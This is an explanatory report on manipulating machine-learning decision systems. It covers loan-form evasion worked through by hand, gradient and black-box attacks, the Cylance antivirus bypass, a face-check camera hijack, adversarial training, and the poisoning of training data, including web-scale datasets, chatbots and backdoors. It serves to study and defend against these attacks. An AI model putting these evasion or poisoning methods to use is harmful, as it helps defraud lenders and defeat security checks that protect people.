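# Manipulating machine-learning decision systems, and why security is a separate requirement from transparency

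## How an automated decision is made and where it can be attacked

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use machine learning to decide, or help people decide, individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, whether a file is malware, whether a card payment is fraud, and which job applicants to interview. A machine-learning model learns its rule from past examples instead of having a programmer write it. It receives an input, such as a loan application, and returns a score, a label or text. The model is one part of a decision system that also includes the data collection before it, the thresholds and checks after it, and the people involved in the process.

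When a decision is worth money, somebody will try to change it. Adversarial machine learning studies how people manipulate learned models and what stops them. A second body of research, and a good deal of law, deals with transparency, meaning who gets to know how a system works and why it decided as it did. Letting anyone inspect a system does not necessarily make it hard to cheat. Consumer credit is a good case for examining this because the chain from application to decision is short and economists have detailed records of insiders cheating it.

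### One loan application, from form to retraining

The lender starts by collecting data. For credit cards, the FDIC (2024), the US agency that insures bank deposits, lists the applicant's payment history, scorecard data, the applicant's whole credit relationship with the bank and, in some cases, a check of income. Some of this comes from credit bureaus and the bank's own records, which the applicant can do little to alter. The rest comes from the applicant, often as PDFs. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) reported that 18 per cent of 1,018 Australian borrowers in an online survey said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan application. The headline overstates this finding, because the survey did not separate borrowers who prepared truthful documents from those who invented figures.

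Brokers and accountants may also handle the documents behind a loan application. In August 2026 Australia's financial-crime agency, AUSTRAC, referred brokers to the authorities over a suspected mortgage fraud scheme (Tchetchenian, 2026, *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe*). *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity* (Martin, 2026) reports that the suspect loans totalled hundreds of millions of dollars and were spread across major lenders. *NAB investigation reveals involvement of accountants in major loan fraud* (Brownlee, 2026) describes a similar case involving accountants, which emerged from an investigation by NAB, one of the country's large banks. A model that assesses such applications can work correctly and still approve the wrong people, because its only input is the numbers on the form.

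Next, someone enters the data and the model scores it. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses the records of 242,011 consumer loan applications made at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's system rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), based on an external credit score, a socio-demographic score, the customer's history with the bank and a financial score covering income, expenses, assets and liabilities. The bank's managers set a threshold of 14, tightened to 11 in January 2009, and the system automatically refused anyone with a worse rating. Loan officers could not overrule a refusal, but they could change the inputs and ask for a new rating.

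On 4 May 2009 one officer entered a loan application for €4,000, with a monthly income of €1,900 and existing liabilities of €23,000. The rating was 12, one notch short of the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950, cut the liabilities to €10,000 and got an 11. The officer then rejected the application by hand, corrected the liabilities to €19,000, saw that the rating missed the cut-off again, put the €10,000 back and booked the loan. This took four scorings and no technical skill. The same manipulation works on any fixed rule with a known cut-off, whether the rule came from a statistician or a learning algorithm.

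Many lenders have a person review applications after the threshold is applied, at least in borderline cases. This adds a check, but an applicant can mislead the reviewer or an accomplice can bribe them, and the reviewer usually reads the same documents that fed the model. Mansour Soltani of OurTop10, the firm behind the Australian survey, told Information Age that fabricated paperwork could become harder for both trained staff and automated checks to spot.

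If the lender approves a loan, the borrower repays or defaults months or years later, and someone records the outcome. The lender sees outcomes only for the loans it made. At the European bank, 116,969 of the 242,011 applications became loans, and the records hold no repayment history for the rest. When the lender later retrains the model, it uses these records as training data. Anyone who could alter an earlier record can therefore influence the next model, as can the data scientists who fit it, the vendors who sell data or ready-made components, and the programmers who maintain the software libraries. The bank's official systems kept only the last scoring of each application, so a model trained on those files would learn from the €10,000 and not from the earlier €19,000.

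### A loan model small enough to work by hand

Real credit models may use hundreds of inputs. Three are enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose a lender scores each applicant as

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 1

where x₁ is income, x₂ is debt and x₃ is the length of the applicant's credit history, and approves the loan when s ≥ 0. The inputs are in standardised units: 0 is the average applicant, and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. Income and a long history help, debt hurts, and debt carries the largest weight. The −1 at the end makes the lender fairly strict, since an applicant who is average in all three respects scores −1 and gets a refusal.

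An applicant with the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) has a somewhat higher income than average, somewhat more debt, and a somewhat longer history. The score is 1.0 − 1.8 + 0.4 − 1 = −1.4, so the lender refuses. Someone who wants this applicant approved has to raise the score by 1.4 points or get the application approved despite it. The only possible targets are the three inputs, the four numbers in the formula (directly or through the data that produced them), the threshold at zero, and the person who acts on the result.

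### What attackers want, know and can do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a widely used vocabulary for these attacks. The current edition, issued in March 2025, treats predictive AI, which includes credit scoring, separately from generative AI such as chatbots. It classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

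Attackers can have three goals. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as approval of the refused applicant's loan. An availability breakdown keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. For example, an attacker could send the lender inputs that take unusually long to process, or spoil so much training data that the model becomes useless to everyone. A privacy compromise extracts information that the lender meant to keep private, either about people, such as whether someone was among the past borrowers in the training data, or about the model itself. This scheme therefore counts model extraction, in which an attacker uses the model's answers to build a working copy, as a privacy compromise, although "confidentiality" is the more natural term and the usual one in the rest of computer security. For generative models, Vassilev and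 colleagues add a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on what the model will produce.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, which in the loan example means the formula and the data behind it. A black-box attacker can submit applications and see the answers, but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between, such as an applicant who knows that the lender looks at income, debt and history but not how it weighs them. Researchers study white-box attacks largely to find out how bad the worst case is, while Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a model. The loan officers at the European bank were effectively black-box attackers,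 and they averaged 1.83 scorings per application, counting honest applications. They needed so few because they knew the cut-off and had a good idea which figures mattered.

The taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems. The right-hand column applies them to the lender.

| Capability | What it lets an attacker do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some of the training records | A broker who files many doctored applications |
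| Model control | Change the model's parameters | An insider, or the supplier of a ready-made model |
| Testing data control | Change an input at the time of use | The applicant, the broker or the loan officer |
| Label limit | Change training records, but not the labels on them | A borrower who shapes the form but cannot write "repaid" in the bank's books |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm or a library it uses | A programmer on an open-source project |
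| Query access | Submit inputs and read the answers | Anyone who can use the lender's online application |

Unlike the other capabilities, label limit describes something the attacker cannot do. It is listed because some poisoning attacks, which tamper with training, work even under that restriction. An attack can also combine capabilities. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. To plant and use one, an attacker usually needs control of some training data first and of an input later.

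In credit scoring, an attacker's capability depends mainly on which inputs the applicant can actually change. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on three kinds of credit model, trained on data from the US platform Lending Club, and lets the attacks alter only features that an applicant could plausibly alter. Many laboratory attacks lack this sensible restriction. The experiment still differs from real lending, because some of the attacks compute the best change from the model's internals, which an applicant rarely sees. It also measures what a model does with altered numbers, not how often real applicants alter them or whether a bank's document checks would catch the changes.

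Vassilev and colleagues also deliberately exclude attacks on the computers around the model, such as a stolen password or a server break-in, which belong to ordinary cybersecurity, and flaws that cause failures without an adversary. A lender still has to deal with both. A draft outline from NIST (2026) starts to connect these concerns by adapting its general catalogue of security controls to organisations that use predictive AI.

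### Errors, attacks, gaming and misuse

A wrong loan decision can come about in several ways that look alike from the outside, and the remedies differ.

Suppose a clerk misreads a payslip and enters an applicant's income too high, so the model approves a loan it should have refused. This error is accidental, and the lender can estimate how often such errors happen by checking a random sample of files. If the applicant gets the same approval by deliberately leaving an existing loan off the form, that is an attack called evasion, which means altering an input when the model is in use so that it decides wrongly. Random samples are much less useful for estimating attacks, because attackers look for the cases where the system is weakest and exploit them repeatedly.

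People game a decision system when they change what it measures about them to get a better decision, without breaking into anything. For example, a loan applicant might move a credit-card balance into a partner's name the week before applying. Every figure on the form is then true, but the household owes as much as it did before. Lawyers and lenders may disagree about whether this is wrong, but better forgery detection will not stop it, because no document has been forged.

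Misuse by the operator reverses the roles, since here the lender is the one doing something it should not. Angel Zhong, a finance professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, gave Information Age an example in advance: a bank that obtains tax data to verify incomes, and then uses it for marketing or pricing. No security measure against outsiders touches this. (In the NIST vocabulary "misuse" means something else, namely users getting forbidden output from a generative model.)

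The European loan officers show how hard it can be to tell manipulation from honest correction, since an officer who rescores an application might be fixing a typing mistake. Berg and colleagues tested this by looking at defaults. If the extra scorings only made the data more accurate, loans with many scorings should have performed no worse than other loans with the same final rating. Instead, a one standard deviation increase in the number of scorings was associated with a 10 to 15 per cent higher default rate, after controlling for the loan, the customer and the officer. Defaults were also higher where the scorings followed each other quickly. When the bank moved its cut-off from 14 to 11, the jump in repeat scorings also moved to the new cut-off, which typing mistakes would not explain.

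Much of this was manipulation, and it is better described as an attack than as misuse by the operator, because the officers worked for the bank but acted against what it wanted from its rating system. The bank made this likely by paying bonuses of up to a quarter of salary for the volume and terms of loans, regardless of defaults, and by leaving its sales targets unchanged after tightening the cut-off. The practice was exposed by a single risk-management system that archived every scoring. The officers generally did not know about this system, and the bank had rarely used it.

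### Security and transparency are different properties

A decision system is secure to the extent that it keeps deciding as intended, stays available and protects confidential information while someone is trying to make it fail. Security is always relative to a particular attacker. For example, a lender may be well protected against lying applicants but vulnerable to a dishonest software supplier. Researchers use the looser term "robustness" for stable behaviour when inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile, whereas the EU's AI Act reserves it for resilience to unintended faults and puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity.

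Transparency means disclosing information about a system, its use or its decisions to a stated audience. The audience matters because a lender can show its formula to a supervisor but keep it from applicants. An explanation is a disclosure of the reasons for a particular decision, such as "we refused this loan because your debts are high for your income."

If the lender with the three-input model publishes its formula on its website, explains every refusal, and does not verify the debts applicants report, its system is fully transparent but insecure. Anyone who can do arithmetic can work out what to write on the form to get approved.

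A second lender uses the same formula but keeps it secret. It checks debts against a credit register and confirms income through what Zhong calls a "verify, don't share" arrangement, in which the tax office tells the lender only whether the declared figure roughly matches its records. The lender logs every scoring, and no officer can change an input without a colleague's signature. Refused applicants get a one-line letter with no reasons. This system is fairly secure against lying applicants and impatient loan officers, but it is opaque to the people it scores, who won't find out from the letter if the register has their debts wrong.

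The second lender's checks protect it, and most of that protection would remain if its formula were published. Secrecy alone is a much weaker defence. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers got past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training their own model to imitate it, then using what they learned from the imitation against the real filter.

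## Altering the input to change the decision

An applicant who cannot touch the lender's formula, records or staff can still change what goes on the form. The refused applicant with the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) is 1.4 points short, and wants to close the gap as cheaply as possible, because every false figure costs effort and might get caught. Evasion is therefore an optimisation problem:

minimise c(δ) subject to s(x + δ) ≥ 0

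Here x is the truthful application, δ is the list of changes to it, c(δ) is what those changes cost the attacker, and s is the lender's score. For a malware filter or a face matcher, the condition becomes "the model gives the answer the attacker wants". The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example. (Where a language model decides, the change can be an instruction hidden in the text, which is called prompt injection.)

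### The cheapest lie on the loan form

Researchers usually judge how hard a change is to make by its size, which can be measured in several ways. One is straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²). By this measure, the score rises fastest when the three changes are proportional to the weights 2, −3 and 1. Each unit of distance in that direction adds √(4 + 9 + 1) = √14 ≈ 3.74 points, so gaining 1.4 points takes 1.4/√14 ≈ 0.374 units. The applicant adds 0.2 to income, takes 0.3 off debt and adds 0.1 to credit history.

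Suppose instead that only the largest single change counts. Then the applicant can move every feature by the same amount ε, which adds 2ε + 3ε + ε = 6ε points, and ε = 1.4/6 ≈ 0.233 is enough. If the applicant can misstate only debt, they must understate it by 1.4/3 ≈ 0.467. All four altered applications below score exactly zero, and the lender approves them.

| What the applicant changes | Income | Debt | History |
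|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (refused) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All three, shortest distance | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All three, equally | 0.733 | 0.367 | 0.633 |
| Debt only | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.4 |
| Income only | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A dishonest applicant cares about effort, which none of these distances quite measures. Forging a payslip takes work, while leaving a loan off the form takes none. If misstating a feature takes effort cᵢ per unit and its weight is wᵢ, each point of score takes effort cᵢ/|wᵢ|, and the easiest plan is to misstate only the feature with the lowest ratio. If every feature takes equal effort per unit, that feature is debt. If the lender starts checking debts and lying about them becomes three times as hard, it is income. The loan officer at the European bank did much the same, changing the income slightly and cutting the liabilities by more than half. An applicant who really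 pays off a debt makes the same change to x, but honestly.

The equal-change case also explains why small changes can fool image classifiers. With three features, each has to change by 0.233. With 3,000 features of the same average weight, the weights sum to 6,000 instead of 6, so each feature has to change by only 0.00023. A photograph has at least that many pixels, so an attacker can spread the change too thinly for anyone to see.

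### Following the gradient

Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found how to use the gradient to produce them for neural networks. The gradient is a list of how much the model's output changes for a small change in each input. For the loan formula it is (2, −3, 1) for every input. For a neural network it varies with the input, but anyone who has the model can compute it with the same procedure used to train the model.

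The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is when the correct answer is y, and ε is the most that any feature may change. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. To get a particular answer t, the attacker subtracts ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)) instead. On the loan model, with "approve" as t and ε = 0.233, this gives the equal-change row of the table.

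One big step can go wrong when the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))]

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back to within ε of the original input. DeepFool, another common method, has no fixed budget. It treats the model as linear around the current point, jumps to where the boundary would then be (the 0.374 calculation) and repeats until the decision flips.

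### When the attacker sees only answers

A black-box attacker can't see the model's gradient but can often estimate it. If the lender's website shows scores, the applicant can raise income by 0.1, see the score go from −1.4 to −1.2 and conclude that income has a weight of 2. The applicant can find all three weights with four queries, including the original. For models with thousands of features, attackers need more sophisticated search methods.

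An attacker can also find the decision boundary from yes-or-no answers alone. The lender refuses the applicant at a debt of 0.6 and would approve at 0. The applicant tries 0.3 (refused), 0.15 (refused) and 0.075 (approved), then halves the remaining interval a few more times to close in on the cutoff of 0.133. Methods such as HopSkipJump extend this to many features by starting from an accepted input and moving along the boundary towards the input the attacker wants to submit.

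An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by training a substitute model, using gradients to find changes that fool it, and trying those changes on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. *REPLICANT* (2026), a malware study, combines a substitute with queries to the real detector. Its software learns an evasion strategy on the substitute, then uses that strategy to choose which changes to make and when to submit a sample to the detector. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) lists rate limits, slow responses and detection among the obstacles to querying a real system. A lender, for example, should notice thirty applications from one person in an afternoon.

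### Inputs that have to make sense

An attacker can change any pixel of a photograph and still have a valid image, but many changes to a loan application make it invalid. Some features cannot change at all, others must be whole numbers or come from a fixed list, and many depend on each other. For example, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an application that lowers only the instalment is inconsistent. *CaFA* (2025) argues that attacks which break such database rules are useless outside the laboratory and give a false picture of how robust a model is. The usual measure, attack success rate, is the share of generated adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. It includes impossible applications unless the experimenters filter them out.

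Malware has a stricter constraint, because the altered program must still do its damage. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes this constraint for Windows programs. A function ψ turns a program m into a list of numbers, x = ψ(m), which the classifier takes as input. In a feature-space attack, the attacker alters x directly, and there may be no working program that has those numbers. In a problem-space attack, the attacker alters m itself, and must produce a program that behaves just as m did but that the classifier labels benign.

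Many published success rates depend on this distinction. *Tarallo* (2025) reports 99 per cent success in feature space against detectors that judge programs by their behaviour. It also presents a version of the attack that modifies real programs while preserving what they do. *DroidBreaker* (2026) re-examined problem-space attacks on Android malware detectors and found that many of them break the app. The original tests had checked too little of what the altered apps still did, so the reported success rates were too high.

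In the credit-scoring experiment by Niewzwaag and colleagues, the attacks could change annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance and utilisation of revolving credit, the stated loan purpose and the postcode. Every continuous feature ranged from 0 to 1, and FGSM and PGD could change each by up to 0.1.

Their logistic regression is a standard credit model whose boundary is a straight line, like the toy lender's. Before any attack, it caught 75.8 per cent of the borrowers who went on to default. This fell to 65.0 per cent under FGSM and 56.2 per cent under DeepFool. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, FGSM got roughly 1,300 more defaulters past the model. PGD, with its 40 steps, did exactly as well as FGSM with one, as one should expect when the gradient points the same way everywhere. A neural network held up better, falling from 77.3 per cent to 69.8 per cent under FGSM and 75.1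 per cent under DeepFool.

These losses are moderate, but even they may overstate what an applicant could do. Income is so skewed that a tenth of its range can be a lot of money. The restriction also applies to each feature separately, so the debt-to-income ratio need not agree with the altered income, and a simple consistency check would catch that mismatch.

### The malware detector that trusted a video game

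In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes step by step how they bypassed Cylance's antivirus product. Cylance, a BlackBerry business, advertised the product's use of machine learning.

They first switched on detailed logging, which showed that the product scored files from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (benign). A slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852. The model was in a file on their own computer, and they could call the product's scoring function directly without decrypting the model. The software turned each program into about 7,000 features, then used three matrix multiplications to turn those into a score. Most of the features were hard to alter without breaking the program, but many could be changed by adding text to the file, because they depended only on which strings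 it contained.

To find strings that would raise a file's score, the researchers examined a separate list of exceptions that let Cylance override the model for certain families of programs. One entry was named after an online game, which they revealed that September to be Rocket League. They guessed that Cylance's engineers had added the entry after the model misjudged the game, and had later retrained the model in a way that favoured the game's text. They bought the game, extracted about five megabytes of strings and appended them to Mimikatz. This raised its score from −852 to 999, though sixty kilobytes of the right strings turned out to be enough.

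As in the loan applicant's case, the method is to find a feature that has a large weight and is easy to change, and to change only that feature. The program still ran because the added text was at the end of the file, where nothing executed it.

Sources disagree on how often the trick worked. Skylight Cyber reported success with all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a US body that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85 per cent and Cylance's own test result as 50 per cent. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was "universal" and said that it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. "Universal" was too strong, since the product still caught some files.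 But a method that works half the time in the vendor's own test, and takes no more skill than pasting text, is a serious failure. The product's other components also failed to block the altered files that Skylight Cyber ran on machines protected by Cylance.

BlackBerry added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed, but the CERT Coordination Center judged that attackers could almost certainly still bypass the model by manipulating the remaining features. In September the researchers reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Vassilev and colleagues class the case as a demonstration rather than a criminal attack.

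### The faces that registered shell companies

Criminals did carry out the attack on a Chinese government face-recognition system, though later retellings have garbled it. The original account is 兰 (2021), *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. A group in Shanghai wanted to register shell companies to issue false VAT invoices, and the government's registration platform required a face check. The group bought high-resolution portraits with matching identity details for 30 yuan each and used an app to animate them, making the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. A specially prepared phone then sent the video to the platform in place of the camera's picture, and the system accepted it as a live person.

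The invoices came to more than 500 million yuan. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converts this to US$76.2 million and adds that prosecutors had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, mistakenly has the pair "fraudulently collect $77 million". The sum is the face value of the invoices, and neither news report states how much the group earned from them. According to a later newspaper report, *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), the courts held those who beat the face check liable for infringing personal information.

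AVID also lists the case under adversarial examples. It counts as evasion in the broad sense, but nobody calculated a perturbation. The face matcher may well have worked correctly, since the face in the video did belong to the person named. The system wrongly assumed that the picture came from a camera with that person in front of it. By contrast, 兰 describes an attack on the model itself, in which a team from RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, computed a pattern from a photograph, put it on a pair of glasses and unlocked 19 models of smartphone in 15 minutes.

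Attackers usually seem to use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the model had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. Forged face videos still work. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a student in Changsha who went to prison after using them to get past payment platforms' checks in thefts of more than 50,000 yuan.

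### Training on attacks

The most widely studied defence is to attack the model while training it. Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ(xᵢ) of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change to each training example that does the most harm. In the outer minimum, the defender adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In practice, the trainer runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of examples, gives the altered examples their correct labels and updates the model on them. This takes a lot of computation, because 40 attack steps mean 40 extra gradient calculations per batch. It also protects only against changes in Δ, the set the trainer anticipated. For images, Δ usually contains every change that keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. For malware, as *REPLICANT* notes, it should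 contain only changes that leave the program working.

Niewzwaag and colleagues trained credit models in a similar way, with one altered example for every four clean ones. The table gives the percentage of defaulters that their logistic regression caught.

| Test data | Ordinary training | Trained on FGSM | Trained on a mix of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| FGSM | 65.0 | 86.8 | 83.4 |
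| DeepFool | 56.2 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Random corruption | 73.7 | 68.7 | 72.2 |

After training on FGSM, the model caught more defaulters when they lied (86.8 per cent) than when they told the truth (71.0 per cent), which is too good to take at face value. This is probably because the attack seems to have altered only defaulters' applications, since the results for borrowers who repaid did not change. The model could then learn to treat traces of tampering as a sign of default. Outside the experiment, many people who repay their loans also round up their income, so tampering would be a much weaker sign of default. The result in the bottom row is more dependable. Training on FGSM did not protect the model against random corruption of the inputs, and the model did slightly worse than one with no defence.

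Image classifiers give the best long-run record of how much adversarial training improves resistance to attack and how much it reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.28 per cent under a standard battery of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of its range. The best ordinary model classified 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so the defended model made about thirteen times as many errors on them.

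Some of that gap arises because the best ordinary models have better designs. Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design and put the average loss of accuracy from the defence at 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has far larger and more varied images. The defended ImageNet models averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 46.7 per cent under an attack half as strong. These figures are not a guide to credit or malware, where the permitted changes are quite different.

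### A guarantee from noise

Adversarial training makes known attacks harder but does not prove that no other attack will succeed. Randomised smoothing does give a proof, within limits. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability at least p_A, and every other answer has probability at most p_B, then no change shorter than

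R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Length here means straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof holds for any model and any attack method. Since the defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, the guarantee comes with a small, stated chance of error.

For the refused loan, noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 × √14 ≈ 1.87, and the model refuses about 77 per cent of the noisy copies. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.77), which gives 0.374. This is exactly the distance to the boundary found earlier, as it must be for a linear model. The certificate is correct but doesn't help the lender much, because it covers only lies smaller than 0.374, and the applicant needs a lie of 0.374. A useful guarantee has to cover changes larger than those an attacker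 can make.

Smoothing with more noise can certify larger changes but makes the model less accurate, and typically only some inputs get a certificate. Gaussian noise also makes little sense for a job category or the bytes of a program. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network's answer stays the same over a whole region of inputs, avoids the noise but takes far more computation as networks grow. The verification software can also be wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, mentions a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

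### Checking the input instead

A lender, unlike a photo classifier, can check whether the input is true. Each feature it verifies drops out of δ in the optimisation problem. If the lender confirms debt with a credit register, the smallest lie that changes the decision is about income, and its size rises from 0.467 to 0.7 standard deviations. If the lender confirms income too, the applicant has to invent an extra 1.4 standard deviations of credit history. If it confirms all three, the applicant has nothing left to alter. These checks don't change the model or reduce its accuracy.

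For credit, checking inputs against outside records is probably the better investment, at least for features with reliable records. It takes money and time, and it can exclude honest people whose records are thin or wrong. It also leads attackers to target the check itself. The Shanghai group beat a verification step by replacing the camera, so the experts 兰 quotes recommended securing the phone as well as the model, by blocking software that takes over the camera, refusing emulated phones and using three-dimensional face sensing.

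Malware cannot be checked against a register, so the equivalent is a second detector that relies on different features. The CERT Coordination Center advised security companies to keep their older methods, such as signatures and fixed rules, alongside machine learning, and advised users to add checks on the network and the mail server.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Published defences against evasion have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues list one team that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that bypassed 13 defences. Talluri describes a re-evaluation of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

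A common reason a model wrongly appears robust is that a defence hides the gradient without moving the decision boundary. Suppose the lender rounds every score down to a whole number before anyone sees it, so that −1.4 becomes −2. A tiny change in income no longer changes the visible score, so the estimated gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction in which to change the input. Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that the model is robust. But understating debt by 0.467 still gets the loan, and an applicant can find that figure as easily as before by repeatedly halving the interval between a refused and an accepted debt.

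A sound test of a defence therefore assumes an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker against a malware detector f paired with a second detector g that looks for signs of tampering. An oblivious attacker only needs a program z′ that f calls benign, f(z′) = 0, and g may catch it. An adaptive attacker looks for a program that satisfies both f(z′) = 0 and g(z′) ≤ τ, where τ is the threshold above which g raises the alarm. Someone who pasted in the old strings after BlackBerry's fix was an oblivious attacker. The CERT Coordination Center's doubts concerned an adaptive attacker, who would search the remaining features for another way to evade detection.

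Testers also have to decide which attacks to count. In Talluri's tests on leading CIFAR-10 models, accuracy averaged over several kinds of change was 23.5 percentage points higher than accuracy under the worst kind. Attackers pick the method that works rather than one at random, so a lender or an antivirus company should judge its model by its accuracy under the worst kind.

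## Corrupting training data and model components

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model. Someone who poisons a lender's training data can make the next model approve bad loans even when every figure on the form is true, whereas an applicant who lies on the form has to lie again for every loan. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself or with a pre-trained component that others build on. The EU's AI Act uses both terms. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006 and consider such attacks difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

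### Ways into the training data

Public data is the easiest for an attacker to reach. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Wikipedia is vulnerable because its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the false text stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the live page, which they usually do within minutes.

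Attackers can also poison training data through website comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to post on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes that feasible, although some sites would block the bots.

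Strangers can directly alter the training data of systems that learn from their users. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after less than a day because users had corrupted it through their conversations. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to change what Gmail's spam filter had learned. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to make it misclassify the family.

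Companies also pay outside contractors to label examples or write model answers. A dishonest contractor can attach the wrong label to a record, which a borrower cannot do. There is less research on how practical this is than on tampering with web pages.

A lender that downloads a ready-made model is exposed to supply-chain attacks, in which the supplier, or someone who broke into the supplier's systems, has tampered with the model. The attacker may have changed the model's parameters, its structure or the code that trains it, so the model can be compromised even if the lender's own data is clean. One attack makes a model worse at recognising chosen categories by manipulating only the random numbers used in training.

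Many systems retrain automatically on records of their own operation. Detectors that guard industrial plants do this because sensor readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept the false signal. In credit, poisoned data can do lasting damage. If it makes the model refuse good applicants from one town, those applicants get no loans to repay, so the lender never collects the repayment records needed to correct the mistake.

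### Lower accuracy, one changed decision, or a backdoor

Some attackers want the whole model to fail. In an early attack on spam filters, attackers sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail too. Another simple method is label flipping, which means giving training records the wrong labels. It can take many mislabelled records to do much damage. In tests reported in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), two models that detect network intrusions were still more than 99 per cent accurate with 10 per cent of the labels corrupted. An attack that lowers accuracy is fairly easy to notice, since model owners routinely measure it.

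A fraudster usually cares about only one decision. If they control the labels, they can add several records to the training data that resemble their planned application and mark them "repaid". Without that control, they have to craft records whose correct labels still mislead the model, which is harder. The target can also be a group, such as everyone applying from one town. These attacks hardly change the model's overall accuracy because they affect so few decisions.

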